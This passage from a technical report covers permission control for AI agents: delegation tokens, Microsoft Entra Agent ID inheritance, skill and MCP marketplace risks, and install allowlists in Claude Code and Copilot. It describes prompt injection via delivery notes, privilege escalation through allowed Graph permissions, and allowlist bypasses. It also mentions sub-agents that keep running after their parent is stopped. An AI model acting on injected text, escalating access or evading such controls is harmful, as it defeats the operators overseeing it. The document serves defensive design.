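| Coordinator | read shipment, read order, create ticket | all ten warehouses | 5,000 | 02:00 |
| Finder | read shipment, read order | warehouse 3 | 1,000 | 01:00 |
| Scan reader | read shipment | warehouse 3 | 200 | 00:30 |

Each row's permissions are a subset of those in the row above. The scan reader has the fewest permissions and is the agent most likely to encounter malicious text, because it reads delivery notes. If a note leads it to request a ticket or a parcel from warehouse 4, the service refuses. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to an agent that analyzes a document for a parent with access to a mailbox. The child may read the document but not write to the mailbox, and the audit record includes the refused attempt and the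 chain of delegations behind it.

Software can check the rule only if it can tell which of two scopes is narrower. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that this requires an agreed ordering of scopes, which depends on the field of work. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) defines an ordering for scopes written as dotted names, in which `crm.*` covers `crm.read` but not `crmx.read`. A limit in the parent's token must also appear in the child's, because leaving it out means no limit. If the finder gave the scan reader a token with no record limit, that token would be broader than the finder's own, and the service would have to reject it.

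### A privileged agent that acts for a weaker one

Suppose the shop also has a refund agent with standing permission to read payments and issue refunds. A malicious delivery note causes the scan reader to send the refund agent a message that parcel 1182 is lost and the customer is owed $40. The refund agent issues the refund under its own identity, and the payment service approves it because the agent has the required refund-issuer role.

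The refund agent, fourth in the chain, has permission to issue refunds, which the coordinator, the finder and the scan reader all lack. The scan reader still gets a refund issued through it, so authority increases at that step. This is the confused deputy problem again, with one agent acting as another's deputy. Wei and Xiong note that researchers found the same failure on Android phones in 2011.

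Under the subset rule, the refund agent could use only the permissions it shares with the agent that asked:

$$\{\text{read shipment}\} \cap \{\text{read payment},\ \text{issue refund}\} = \varnothing$$

The intersection is empty, so the service would refuse the refund. If lost parcels should lead to refunds, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires a new grant from an independent authority, such as a manager or a separate refund policy. The scan reader's parent can't provide this grant because it doesn't have the permission either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent should never treat another agent's output as proof of authorization, and that each privileged action needs a new check.

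The rule protects the shop only if the refund agent has to use the authority it receives with the request. An agent that keeps its own refund credential can ignore the delegation chain and issue the refund anyway. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) therefore has the agent act under the token it receives rather than its own standing authority.

### Which systems enforce the rule

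OAuth token exchange can narrow a token at each handoff, but only if the authorization server's policy requires it. Each exchange also normally requires a request to that server, which Niyikiza considers a poor fit for agents that make many calls in quick succession. The token's list of earlier actors is only a history, so a service can't use it to verify that the handoffs reduced the token's authority.

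Agents from different organizations can find and call one another through a protocol called A2A. Wei and Xiong point out that its signed agent card establishes who the other agent claims to be but doesn't limit the authority passed to it. A2A leaves that limit to developers, though an extension called cA2A is meant to add it.

Niyikiza and Asor both propose tokens that an agent can narrow without contacting a server. The enforcement point receives the whole chain of tokens, checks every signature, confirms that each token is no broader than its parent, and checks the requested action against the last token. Each child token is tied to a specific parent, so nobody can attach it to a broader one. Both proposals are individual drafts, and Niyikiza's expires on December 17, 2026.

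| System | What it enforces | What it leaves to developers |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | the limits in the authorization server's policy | writing a policy that narrows every handoff |
| A2A | the signed identity of the other agent | limiting the authority passed to it |
| Niyikiza's and Asor's drafts | no token broader than its parent | keeping other credentials away from the agents |
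| Claude Code | no child skips all prompts unless its parent does | listing each child's tools and servers |
| Codex | the parent's sandbox policy by default, and one level of sub-agents | narrowing each child's tools and servers |

Asor warns that a parent's broader token stays valid even when its child's token is narrowed, so anyone who takes over the parent still has its full authority. Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for tokens at the end of a chain, ties each token to a key that its holder must prove it has, and suggests a low limit on chain depth, such as five. The token format doesn't limit how many children a parent may have.

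Stopping a parent agent may not stop its sub-agents either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes sub-agents that keep running unnoticed after an administrator terminates their parent. If the shop suspends the coordinator at 00:10, the scan reader's token remains valid until 00:30 unless the shop also revokes it. The host therefore needs a record of which agent started which, so that one suspension can stop the whole chain.

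## Inherited permissions in Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft Entra Agent ID is designed to let agents inherit privileges. An administrator approves a permission once, on a template, and every agent created from the template receives it. Agent ID adds accounts for agents to Entra ID, Microsoft's directory service, where an organization keeps its user accounts, applications and administrative roles. Agent ID became generally available on May 1, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). Copilot Studio and Foundry, Microsoft's products for building agents, use it.

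### Four objects

Each organization has its own separate directory in Entra ID, called a tenant. Within a tenant, Agent ID divides the work of a normal account among several objects:

| Object | Purpose | Credential | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | template for one kind of agent | yes | defines what agents may inherit, but grants nothing |
| Blueprint principal | represents the blueprint in one tenant and creates its agents | none of its own | holds the grants that agents can inherit |
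| Agent identity | the account an agent works under | none of its own | inherited grants and its own direct grants |
| Agent user | optional user account for one agent identity, for services such as mailboxes and Teams | none of its own | its own, from roles and groups |

Suppose the online shop moves its parcel agents to this system. It creates one blueprint for them and one agent identity for each of its ten warehouses. The ten agents can have different permissions, but they all depend on the blueprint's credential to sign in.

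### From the blueprint's credential to an agent's token

Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes two token exchanges for an agent that works without a user:

1. The host presents the blueprint's credential and specifies which agent identity it wants to use. Entra ID returns an exchange token for that agent.
2. The host presents the exchange token as the agent identity's credential and asks for access to a particular service. Entra ID confirms that the blueprint is the agent's parent and issues an access token for the service.

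The access token identifies the agent and contains the agent's permissions. If the agent acts for a signed-in user, the second exchange also includes the user's token. Acting as an agent user takes a third exchange.

A blueprint can get tokens only for its own agents, and each agent has only one blueprint. Anyone who holds the blueprint's credential can therefore act as any of its agents, but not as an agent from another blueprint.

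### Two conditions for inheritance

Inheritance depends on two decisions, usually by different people. The blueprint's developer has to make the permission inheritable, and an administrator in the tenant has to consent to it on the blueprint principal. If either condition is missing, the agents don't inherit the permission. When Entra ID issues a token, it adds the inherited permissions to any that an administrator has granted to the agent directly:

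$$P_{\text{agent}} = P_{\text{direct}} \cup (P_{\text{consented}} \cap P_{\text{inheritable}})$$

The blueprint also has a list called required resource access, where administrators can see what the agents need before approving anything. Microsoft explains that agents can also inherit permissions not on this list. The developer's software can request another permission later, and if an administrator consents, every agent can inherit it. An administrator who reads only the original list may underestimate what the agents can do.

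### Listed permissions and "allAllowed"

Each permission belongs to a resource application, which is the service that the permission gives access to. For example, Microsoft Graph covers an organization's directory, mail, files and Teams messages. For each resource application, a developer can list the permissions that agents may inherit or choose a setting called `allAllowed`.

The identity security company Semperis explains that `allAllowed`, despite its name, gives agents only the permissions an administrator has granted to the blueprint principal, not every permission the service offers. It also covers future grants, so a permission that an administrator approves later will reach every existing agent without anyone changing the blueprint.

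Suppose all ten parcel agents need `User.Read.All` to look up the manager who approves a rebooking. The agent for warehouse 3 also needs `Group.Read.All`, because several managers there share the job through a group. The administrator approves both permissions on the blueprint principal. Under `allAllowed`, all ten agents receive both, for a total of 20 grants when only 11 are needed. If the blueprint lists only `User.Read.All`, the agents inherit only that, and the administrator has to grant `Group.Read.All` directly to the warehouse 3 agent.

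A direct grant also works under `allAllowed`, provided the administrator makes it on the agent identity and not on the blueprint principal. In Microsoft's example, a developer makes nothing inheritable for an agent that performs sensitive administrative tasks, so that each installation needs a new decision.

### Where the documentation disagrees

Listing the permissions an agent can inherit is the better choice for least privilege, but Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether this option is available. Microsoft's guide to managing agent identities recommends starting with a list of essential permissions, but its main explanation of inheritance describes only "all allowed" and "none". Semperis found the list option documented only for the beta version of the Graph API, with a maximum of 40 delegated scopes per resource application, and used a list successfully in a walkthrough.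 A developer who relies on this setting should check the permissions in an actual token.

Sources also disagree on which kinds of permission agents inherit. A delegated scope lets an agent act on a user's behalf, while an application role lets it act by itself, often across the whole tenant. Despite its name, an application role is a single permission, so "application permission" is a clearer term. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) and Microsoft's management guide describe inheritance only for delegated scopes, but Microsoft's main explanation includes both kinds.

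Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) supports the broader account with a test in which a newly created agent received an application permission through inheritance alone. Semperis reports that inheritance originally appeared mainly with delegated permissions, which may explain the narrower descriptions. Semperis was also able to list individual application permissions for inheritance, although Microsoft doesn't document this option.

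The limit on resource applications per blueprint is 60 in Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints*, 50 in Microsoft's edition of the same guide for Azure China, and 10 in the management guide. Semperis also gives 60, so 60 is probably the current limit outside China. Even a limit of 10 would do little to contain an agent, because Microsoft Graph counts as one resource application.

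### Roles and permissions that Microsoft blocks

Microsoft blocks administrators from granting some roles and permissions to agents. It reasons that many powerful directory functions were designed for a careful human administrator, and that an agent could delete users or change security settings quickly and on a large scale.

Microsoft publishes a list of the directory roles an agent may hold. Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator and User Administrator are not on it. Microsoft describes the permitted roles as lower-privileged, but the list has more than 80 entries and includes Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and AI Administrator. Semperis tried to assign agent users the 32 roles that Microsoft marks as privileged and succeeded with three: Global Reader, Security Reader and AI Administrator. Microsoft doesn't mark Exchange Administrator as privileged, although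 Semperis considers it one of the most sensitive roles in practice.

In earlier documentation, Microsoft also barred agents from custom roles. It has since removed this restriction, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks documentation changes. Administrators can now write a role for an agent's task instead of choosing the closest built-in role, which may be much broader than the task requires.

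For Graph permissions, Microsoft takes the opposite approach and lists what agents may not have. The list in Microsoft's overview has 59 entries, including permissions to change every user account, manage all applications and read all Teams chats. According to Microsoft's authorization guide, "tenant-wide write or control isn't allowed for agents". The list can guarantee this only if it includes every permission that has a similar effect under another name.

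### Compass Security's tests

Compass Security tested that guarantee in research published in June 2026. It tried to assign 1,041 permissions from 79 resource applications to agent identities. Entra ID blocked 97 and allowed 944, or about 91%.

Most of the allowed permissions were not especially dangerous, but Compass Security classed six as dangerous or relevant to control of the whole tenant. All six were application permissions for Microsoft Graph. Two of them closely resemble permissions on Microsoft's blocked list:

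| Blocked permission | Similar permission that was allowed | What the allowed permission made possible |
|---|---|---|
| `Application.ReadWrite.All` | `Application.ReadUpdate.All` | adding credentials to existing applications |
| `RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory` | `RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory` | assigning directory roles, including Global Administrator |

An agent therefore could not hold the Global Administrator role, but one with the second allowed permission could assign it to someone else. The other four dangerous permissions concern eligibility for directory roles and access to privileged groups.

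In its tests, Compass Security observed no restrictions on which Azure RBAC roles an administrator could assign to an agent identity, including Owner. These roles control access to cloud resources such as servers and databases.

An administrator still has to grant these permissions, so the results do not show that agents normally have them. Microsoft's blocks are a second line of defense if an administrator grants them by mistake or is tricked into it. Compass Security spent about two weeks on the research and warns that the product is changing quickly. The research did not cover Conditional Access, Entra ID's system of rules for when an account may get a token. Administrators can repeat the attempted assignments in a test tenant to see how Entra ID behaves now, and should check existing grants for the six permissions.

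### Finding inherited permissions

Compass Security also found that inherited permissions did not appear on the agent identity. Microsoft confirms this for its administration website and for Graph, and says they are visible only in the agent's token. A reviewer who opened the warehouse 3 agent's record would see its direct grants but not its inherited permissions. To find those, they would also need to check which permissions the blueprint makes inheritable and which ones an administrator has granted to the blueprint principal.

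This falls short of the RBAC ideal that a role's permissions should be as easy to list as its members. Semperis reports that the beta version of Microsoft Graph recently gained two properties that show an agent's inherited grants, but the standard version, v1.0, still lacks them. An audit program that uses v1.0 may therefore report a highly privileged agent as having few permissions or none. Compass Security's free audit tool, EntraFalcon, includes inherited permissions in its analysis.

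Microsoft says that audit logs do not distinguish agent identities from other identities by default, so investigators have to look up each account's type. They can filter the separate sign-in logs for agents.

### One credential for many agents

Datadog Security Labs points out that a normal application has one identity per tenant, whereas a blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in a tenant, each with an optional agent user. One stolen blueprint credential gives access to all of them. According to Microsoft's documentation, the 250 cap applies only when other companies' management platforms create agents without a signed-in user, and not to Foundry, Copilot Studio or requests made on behalf of a user.

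The number of agents matters less than the range of things they can do. If a blueprint has $n$ agents and $P_i$ is the set of permissions for agent $i$, someone with the blueprint's credential can use

$$P_{\text{credential}} = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} P_i$$

If 250 agents have the same two permissions over the same data, the credential grants those two permissions, just as it would with a single agent. But if the shop adds its refund agent to the parcel agents' blueprint, someone who steals the credential from the parcel system can also issue refunds. Short-lived tokens offer little protection, because the thief can use the credential to get new ones.

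An attacker who controls an account that can add a credential to a blueprint may not need to steal the existing one. Compass Security ran about 460 tests to find out which roles, owners and permissions could change Agent ID objects, and 60 of the attempted actions succeeded. Blueprint owners could perform every tested action on their blueprints, including adding a credential. Accounts with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role could do the same. In one demonstration, an attacker who controlled a blueprint owner's account made that account a Global Administrator, because one of the blueprint's agents had permission to assign roles. A developer who owns a blueprint may look like an ordinary user in a role review but be able to do everything its agents can.

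Agents are also allowed to hold the AI Administrator role. If the role gives an agent the same control over blueprints that it gives a person, a misled agent with the role could take over other agents. Compass Security does not report testing this, but the risk is a good reason not to give the role to agents.

The risk can extend beyond one organization. A software company can publish a blueprint for customers to add to their own tenants. Each agent identity belongs to a single customer's tenant, but the publisher keeps the credential. If three customers each had 250 agents from the same blueprint, one stolen credential would give access to all 750. Datadog Security Labs demonstrated such a compromise in a second article and compared the risk to the Midnight Blizzard incident, in which attackers compromised an application in one tenant and gained elevated privileges in another.

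Disabling individual agents would not stop such an attacker. Compass Security found that a blueprint principal can always create new agents, even when the relevant permission does not appear on the administration website. The new agents inherit whatever permissions the administrator has approved. To cut off access, a customer has to disable the blueprint in its tenant or delete the blueprint principal.

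### The gain from central control

The same structure makes it easier to manage many agents. According to Microsoft, disabling a blueprint prevents all its agents from signing in, and one Conditional Access policy can cover them all. After a faulty update to the parcel agents, an administrator could stop all ten at once instead of finding each account while the agents kept changing bookings. Agent identities also cannot have their own credentials, so an attacker can't take over an agent by adding a password to its account.

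Microsoft says that Entra ID does not enforce Conditional Access when a blueprint gets a token to create agents. Entra Diff notes that policies aimed at agent identities also do not apply when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, because Entra ID evaluates the user's policies instead. The publisher of a blueprint can disable it in every tenant at once, but this may stop agents that other organizations depend on.

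A blueprint leaves fewer credentials to steal than giving each agent its own, but it makes each theft more damaging. With separate credentials, 250 agents would mean 250 credentials to protect and replace, but stealing one would expose only one agent. AWS's warning about shared keys applies here too, although a blueprint's agents at least keep separate permissions and separate names in the logs. To reduce the chance of theft, Microsoft recommends managed identities, for which Azure stores and replaces the credential automatically, and advises against client secrets in production.

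Agents that do the same job with the same permissions can reasonably share a blueprint, since its credential then gives access to little more than one of them could reach. Agents with more powerful permissions should have separate blueprints. The shop could keep its ten parcel agents on one blueprint and give the refund agent its own, with a different owner and no inheritable permissions. The shop would then have one more credential to manage and one more blueprint to disable in an emergency, but a credential stolen from the parcel system would no longer expose refunds.

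A customer using another company's blueprint can't make this division itself or replace a stolen credential, so its main protection is to limit the permissions it approves. Compass Security advises against granting high-impact permissions to blueprints from outside the organization unless there is a clear need and suitable monitoring.

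## Controlling which tools can be installed

An agent with its own identity and narrow roles can still gain new abilities when somebody installs a tool for it. According to Anthropic, anyone who runs Claude Code can connect any MCP server by default, and installing a skill only requires copying a folder. OWASP covers malicious components in its agentic supply chain entry (ASI04), but a non-malicious tool can also expand what an agent does. The owner needs to know what each kind of installation adds before deciding who may approve it.

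### Skills, local code and remote connectors

A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent sees the name and description of every installed skill and reads the full instructions when it judges that a task calls for them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) states that installing a skill grants "the standing to direct the agent, not new privilege". A skill can't give the shop's support agent the refund-issuer role, but if the agent already has that role, a skill can tell it to refund every customer who complains. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model receives a skill's instructions alongside its developer's, with nothing to mark the skill's as untrusted.

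A skill can also remove a check on privileges that the session already has, because its author can list tools that Claude Code will then use without asking the user. The list doesn't restrict the skill to those tools. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores the list. A reviewer therefore has to know which program will load the skill.

Local code is a program on the host machine, such as a local MCP server or a script that comes with a skill. Like any program that the host starts, it inherits the rights of the host's account, regardless of how well the model behaves. The model normally receives only the output of a skill's script, so it can't detect what else the script did. Local code may add little to what an agent with a command line can already reach, but it can give an agent with two or three narrow tools everything the host account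 can do.

A remote connector runs on somebody else's servers and uses its own credential to act on an outside service. For example, a connector to a parcel carrier might let the agent book deliveries, which it could not do before. The connector can't read files on the host, but it receives whatever the agent sends it, and its replies can contain malicious instructions.

| What somebody installs | Where it runs | Authority it uses | What it adds |
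|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with instructions only | in the model's input | the session's existing permissions | influence over how the agent uses them |
| Local code | on the host machine | the account that runs the host program | a program that can use that account without the model |
| Remote connector | on the provider's servers | the connector's own credential | permissions at an outside service |

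One package can combine all of these, so a reviewer should classify it by its most powerful part. A plugin, for example, can bundle skills with MCP servers, and a skill with a script contains both instructions and local code.

Li and colleagues compare skills with ChatGPT plugins, an earlier type of extension that was easier to review. OpenAI introduced plugins in 2023. A plugin's developer had to declare each operation and its arguments, the code ran on the developer's own servers, and every plugin was reviewed before publication. Few developers or users adopted plugins, and OpenAI closed the system in April 2024. MCP kept declared operations but dropped the mandatory review. Skills also replaced the declared operations with ordinary prose, which almost anyone can write, but reviewers then have no fixed list of operations to check.

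### What skills bring into play

Pandey and colleagues measured how much of an agent's existing authority its skills use. They scanned 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, in July and August 2026. One language model read every file in each package. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, and a second model assessed the records of most of these runs.

Half of the listings contained evidence that they could run shell commands, 35% that they could read files, 31% that they could write files, 31% that they could use the network, and 13% that they could access credentials. Seven in ten had at least one capability that the researchers class as elevated. Only 338 listings, or 5.4%, looked malicious or suspicious. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were openly published hacking tools.

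A marketplace that screens only for malice will miss most of the risky skills. Of the 1,621 skills in the top two exposure levels, 1,306 showed no sign of bad intent. The researchers read 140 of the apparently benign skills in full and found no missed threats. These skills are risky because of what an agent could do while following them, for instance if an attacker's text reached the agent at the same time.

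Authors' declarations don't help much. Of 6,061 listings with a readable header, only 770 listed any pre-approved tools, and 59% of those lists left out something the package could do. Some of the same lists were among the 39% that included tools the package didn't need, a flaw that matters more for access control because it removes confirmation prompts for no benefit. The format also has no way to declare access to credentials in a form that software can check.

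Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces work out each package's capabilities from its contents and look at dangerous combinations. In their sample, 397 listings could both reach credentials and use the network, few enough for people to read by hand.

The percentages are tentative. Three of the researchers work at Metano Labs, which built and runs the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. When the team rescanned 89 listings, the scanner gave the same verdict for 84% of them. The sample also leaves out the most and least popular skills, so the percentages may not hold for a whole marketplace. In the sandbox, only about one listing in twelve was seen using a shell, but a single run exercises few of a package's functions.

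### Malicious skills and scanners that disagree

Attackers have used skill marketplaces on a large scale. Li and colleagues report that a campaign in February 2026 used at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace to steal credentials from people who installed them. Another campaign, in July 2026, collected cloud credentials and the keys that developers use to log in to servers, and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

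A marketplace can scan each skill before publishing it, but scanners often disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. ClawHub's own automated review, which uses a language model, had classified the skills as clean, suspicious or malicious.

| Scanner | What it examines | Flagged, all skills | Flagged, "suspicious" skills | Flagged, "malicious" skills |
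|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | known malware in the package's files | 7.75% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | risky patterns in code and text | 6.57% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | instructions and declared capabilities | 48.71% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one. All three flagged just 468, or 0.69% of the whole collection. The scanners look for different things, so a marketplace that relied on one would miss threats that the others detect. VirusTotal recognizes a password stealer but not a non-malicious skill with far too much authority, which SkillSpector tends to flag. No scanner flagged 24.3% of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious. For these skills, the review relied on other evidence, such as the skill's origin.

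ClawHub's verdicts don't prove what the skills do. SkillSpector also relies partly on a language model, so it may agree with the review because both make similar mistakes. The disagreement between scanners is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on which one is right.

A flag can be useful even when the skill isn't malicious. ClawHub marked a television controller from a known OpenClaw maintainer as suspicious because it accepted commands through channels its description did not make clear. A company might still want the skill, but it should know about those channels before installing it.

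Newer scanners do better on benchmarks. The scanner in *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) found 95.9% of the bad skills in a public test and wrongly flagged 4.22% of the good ones. At those rates, if 50 of every 1,000 submitted skills were bad, it would catch 48 of them and wrongly flag about 40 good ones. Nearly half of the flagged skills would be good, so a person would still have to check everything it flagged.

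Gandhi and colleagues also ran the scanner on 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills. Three analysts confirmed 53 of its 59 findings. These were unintended weaknesses, such as instructions that let the author of a web page decide which commands the agent runs. A skill's popularity is therefore not a good reason to skip reviewing it. Pandey and colleagues found that more popular skills had somewhat more exposure.

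### Installation as an administrative permission

The early RBAC literature already separates using permissions from changing them. In their 1996 framework, Sandhu and colleagues keep administrative roles apart from ordinary ones, and an ordinary role cannot contain an administrative permission. ARBAC97, a model that Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer published in 1999, adds rules for who may change which roles. One type of rule controls the assignment of permissions to roles:

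$$\textit{can-assignp} \subseteq AR \times CR \times 2^{R}$$

Here $AR$ is the set of administrative roles, $CR$ the set of conditions and $2^R$ the set of all groups of ordinary roles. A rule $(a, c, Z)$ means that a person with administrative role $a$ may add a permission to any role in the group $Z$ if the permission meets condition $c$. The condition depends on which roles already contain the permission.

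The shop could use this to make its list of approved tools a prerequisite. A tool reviewer may add a permission, such as "track parcel with carrier", to a role called approved-tools, which no agent holds. A role administrator may then copy a permission into parcel-finder or ticket-opener only if it is already in approved-tools. Neither person alone can give an agent a new tool. ARBAC97 has separate rules for revocation, so the shop can let on-call staff remove a tool at night without letting them add one.

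NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, takes a similar position on ordinary software. Control CM-7, least functionality, requires organizations to configure systems to provide only essential capabilities, and one of its enhancements requires an allowlist of programs that may run. CM-11 requires a policy on software that users install, along with enforcement and monitoring, and one of its enhancements limits installation to users with explicit privileged status. A company that controls only installation may not stop a program that arrives another way. If it controls only execution, unapproved tools can accumulate and start working when somebody loosens a setting.

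Giving an agent permission to install tools is particularly risky. An administrator who reviews the agent's roles assumes that its tools are known. If the agent can add tools, an attacker can use text in a delivery note to lead it to add one, and so influence what the agent can do from then on. The agent can also inherit the permission. If it runs in Leo's login, it can install whatever Leo can, so the shop has to withhold the permission from the session as well as from the agent's own account.

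Installing a skill is a file copy, so an agent that can write to the folder it loads skills from can install them, even if no role administrator has granted it an "install" permission. The operating system should make that folder read-only for the agent.

The strongest case against a separate permission is that useful agents extend themselves. A coding agent may write a small script that works and want to keep it. Waiting a week for approval would lose much of the benefit, and people who find the process too slow may work around it. The shop could let agents create tools freely in a sandbox with no credentials or access to customer data, and require approval only when a tool leaves it. Reviewers could also quickly approve skills that contain only writing advice. About half of the listings in Pandey and colleagues' sample scored zero for exposure, although some still had an elevated capability.

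### One request from proposal to removal

In its nightly report, the parcel agent notes that one carrier's scans reach the shop six hours late and suggests a connector the carrier publishes. The suggestion has no effect by itself. The warehouse manager who owns the agent files a request that names the task (reading a parcel's latest scan), the agent and the role that would use the connector.

A security engineer reviews the package. It is a local MCP server that signs in to the carrier's service, so installing it adds both local code and a way to use a new credential. It offers tools to track a parcel, list bookings, book a delivery and cancel a delivery, but the agent needs only the first of these four. The engineer also checks which programs the server starts and where it sends data.

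The review has to include the tools the agent already has. Gandhi and colleagues describe a backup skill that copies login keys into a shared folder and a debugging skill that uploads recent files from that folder. Each has a legitimate purpose, but an attacker who can influence the agent could make it run both in turn and publish the keys. They found two such combinations in real repositories. One linked a skill that retrieves past conversations to a skill that posts messages in Slack.

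Once satisfied, the engineer pins the version by recording the exact release and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. The programs the server depends on need pinning too. In Pandey and colleagues' study, 99% of the listings that declared dependencies had at least one without a fixed version. The engineer stores the approved copy in the company's repository so that later installations don't fetch something different from the internet.

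A company can approve a tool by changing a settings file. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* recommends keeping the Copilot settings in a private repository if a company wants a review process and an audit history. The engineer proposes the change, and a second person accepts it. Anyone who can change that repository's main branch without review can in effect approve tools for the whole company, so no agent should have write access there.

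A role administrator then adds "track parcel with carrier" to parcel-finder and leaves out the other three tools. The carrier issues a credential that only allows reading tracking data. If the agent later tries to book a delivery through this connector, the shop's enforcement point blocks the request, and the carrier would reject it if it got through.

When the carrier speeds up its ordinary data feed, the shop no longer needs the connector. The role administrator removes the permission and the carrier cancels the credential before anyone deletes the program, because changes to settings can take time to reach an agent. GitHub says Copilot programs pick up such changes within about an hour. In Claude Code, an interactive session disconnects a centrally provided server once it reads the new settings, but an unattended run keeps the server until it finishes. If the credential still worked, a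 nightly job could use a withdrawn tool until morning.

Removing a skill also means checking what it left behind. Li and colleagues point out that agents read standing instructions from certain files every time they start. A skill that has edited one of these files can still influence the agent after its own folder is deleted. Removing a skill from a marketplace also doesn't delete the copies on users' machines.

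### Claude Code's fixed set and filters

Anthropic offers administrators two main ways to control MCP servers in Claude Code. The stricter one is a file called `managed-mcp.json`, which contains a fixed set of servers. When the file is in place, the command for adding a server fails, and Claude Code won't load servers from plugins or from a user's own settings. Only a process with administrator privileges can write to the file's location, so an agent running under an ordinary account can't change it. Users can still read the file, and Anthropic warns against putting keys in it.

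Allow and deny lists apply after a user or plugin adds a server, when Claude Code decides whether to load it. Each entry matches a remote server's address, a local server's exact command or a server's name. Anthropic says that names are not a security control, because users choose them and can call any server `github`. If an allowlist contains any addresses, every remote server must match one of them, and if it contains any commands, every local server must match one of those.

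These lists can be weaker than they look. Unless the administrator turns on a lock, Claude Code combines the company's allowlist with the user's own, so a user can approve more servers. Command matching checks every argument but not the environment variables, some of which can change what a program loads when it starts. A rule that denies a web address without specifying a port covers only the standard port, so it does not block a server on another port of the same host.

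The fixed set doesn't cover connectors that Anthropic's desktop app passes to Claude Code. Administrators have to manage those in the organization's settings on claude.ai. The set also doesn't cover skills that somebody copies into a folder, because it governs MCP servers.

Administrators can allow or block whole plugin marketplaces. On claude.ai, Anthropic checks the allowlists and blocklists when somebody adds a marketplace from a Git repository. Because the control applies to marketplaces rather than individual plugins, its value depends on how carefully each marketplace's owner reviews the plugins in it.

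### GitHub Copilot's registry and managed settings

GitHub's older control relies on a private registry, a company's own catalog of MCP servers. GitHub's *Restrict MCP server access to a custom registry* describes a "Registry only" setting that lets only servers from the catalog run. According to *MCP private registry enforcement*, Copilot compares only a server's name or ID, and users can bypass the restriction by editing configuration files. The current page still states that strict prevention of installation "is not yet available". GitHub may never add it, since *MCP server usage in your company* lists the registry method as a preview that is "not prioritized for development".

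GitHub now recommends managed settings instead. *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) announced allow and deny lists for general use on August 6. The lists match servers on the same three criteria as Claude Code's, and GitHub gives the same warning about names. If Copilot can't verify a configuration, it blocks the server.

Sources differ on whether server allowlists stop installation. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* describes an allowlist of servers "permitted to run". Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, which covers the VS Code editor, says the same list limits which servers developers can install and run. It also says VS Code rechecks edited configurations, so developers can't bypass the list by keeping an approved server's name and changing its address. An administrator who needs to prevent installation should test this by trying to install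 a harmless server that is not on the list.

Copilot also combines allowlists more safely than Claude Code does by default. As with permissions, the difference is between an intersection and a union. If several sources define a list, Copilot requires a server to be on all of them, while Claude Code accepts a server on any of them unless the administrator has turned on the lock.

In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a setting that restricts plugin installation to listed marketplaces. Each marketplace is identified by its source, such as a repository or web address, and an empty list blocks all marketplaces. Unlike the private registry, this setting acts before installation.

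| Control | Matches on | What it stops | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: fixed server set | the servers in the file | installation and execution | desktop connectors; skills |
| Claude Code: allow and deny lists | address, command or name | execution | users can extend the allowlist if it isn't locked |
| Claude Code: marketplace lists | marketplace | adding a marketplace | bad plugins in an approved marketplace |
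| Copilot: private registry | name or ID | execution | users can edit configuration files |
| Copilot: managed server lists | address, command or name | execution, and in VS Code also installation, according to Microsoft | some servers are exempt |
| Copilot: marketplace list | marketplace source | plugin installation | bad plugins in an approved marketplace |

The exemptions from Copilot's server lists matter most in the cloud, where the lists don't apply to servers that a repository defines in a custom agent profile. Someone who can edit the repository may therefore be able to add a server. GitHub suggests using a firewall to block the addresses these servers need. Administrators also can't use the deny list to block Copilot's built-in GitHub server.

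Each of these controls is specific to one program. VS Code can also run Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, but they can't enforce Copilot's settings, so VS Code disables them by default when those settings apply. An administrator can allow them again, but they then run without Copilot's limits on tools and plugins. A company that uses several agents has to configure and test each one.

### A shell can bypass the list

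A server allowlist controls what a program loads as a tool. It doesn't apply when an agent with a general shell tool downloads another program and runs it directly, because no server is added. Half of the skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample appeared able to use a shell, so an administrator who restricts servers but not the shell leaves the larger route for installing tools open.

Blocking particular commands helps only a little. GitHub's rules match a shell command's text or its opening words, and an agent can often get the same result with a different command. Removing the shell is safer for an agent that doesn't need one, like the shop's parcel agent.

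A coding agent usually needs a shell, but a sandbox can limit what an unapproved program could reach. GitHub's managed settings can require a sandbox for shell commands and local MCP servers, block outbound network access, and refuse to run anything if the sandbox isn't available. The sandbox doesn't cover remote MCP servers. Rules that allow only certain web addresses are weaker on Windows, where they depend on each program respecting the proxy settings. The tools that remain available need checks on each call, which the next section covers.

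### Updates after approval

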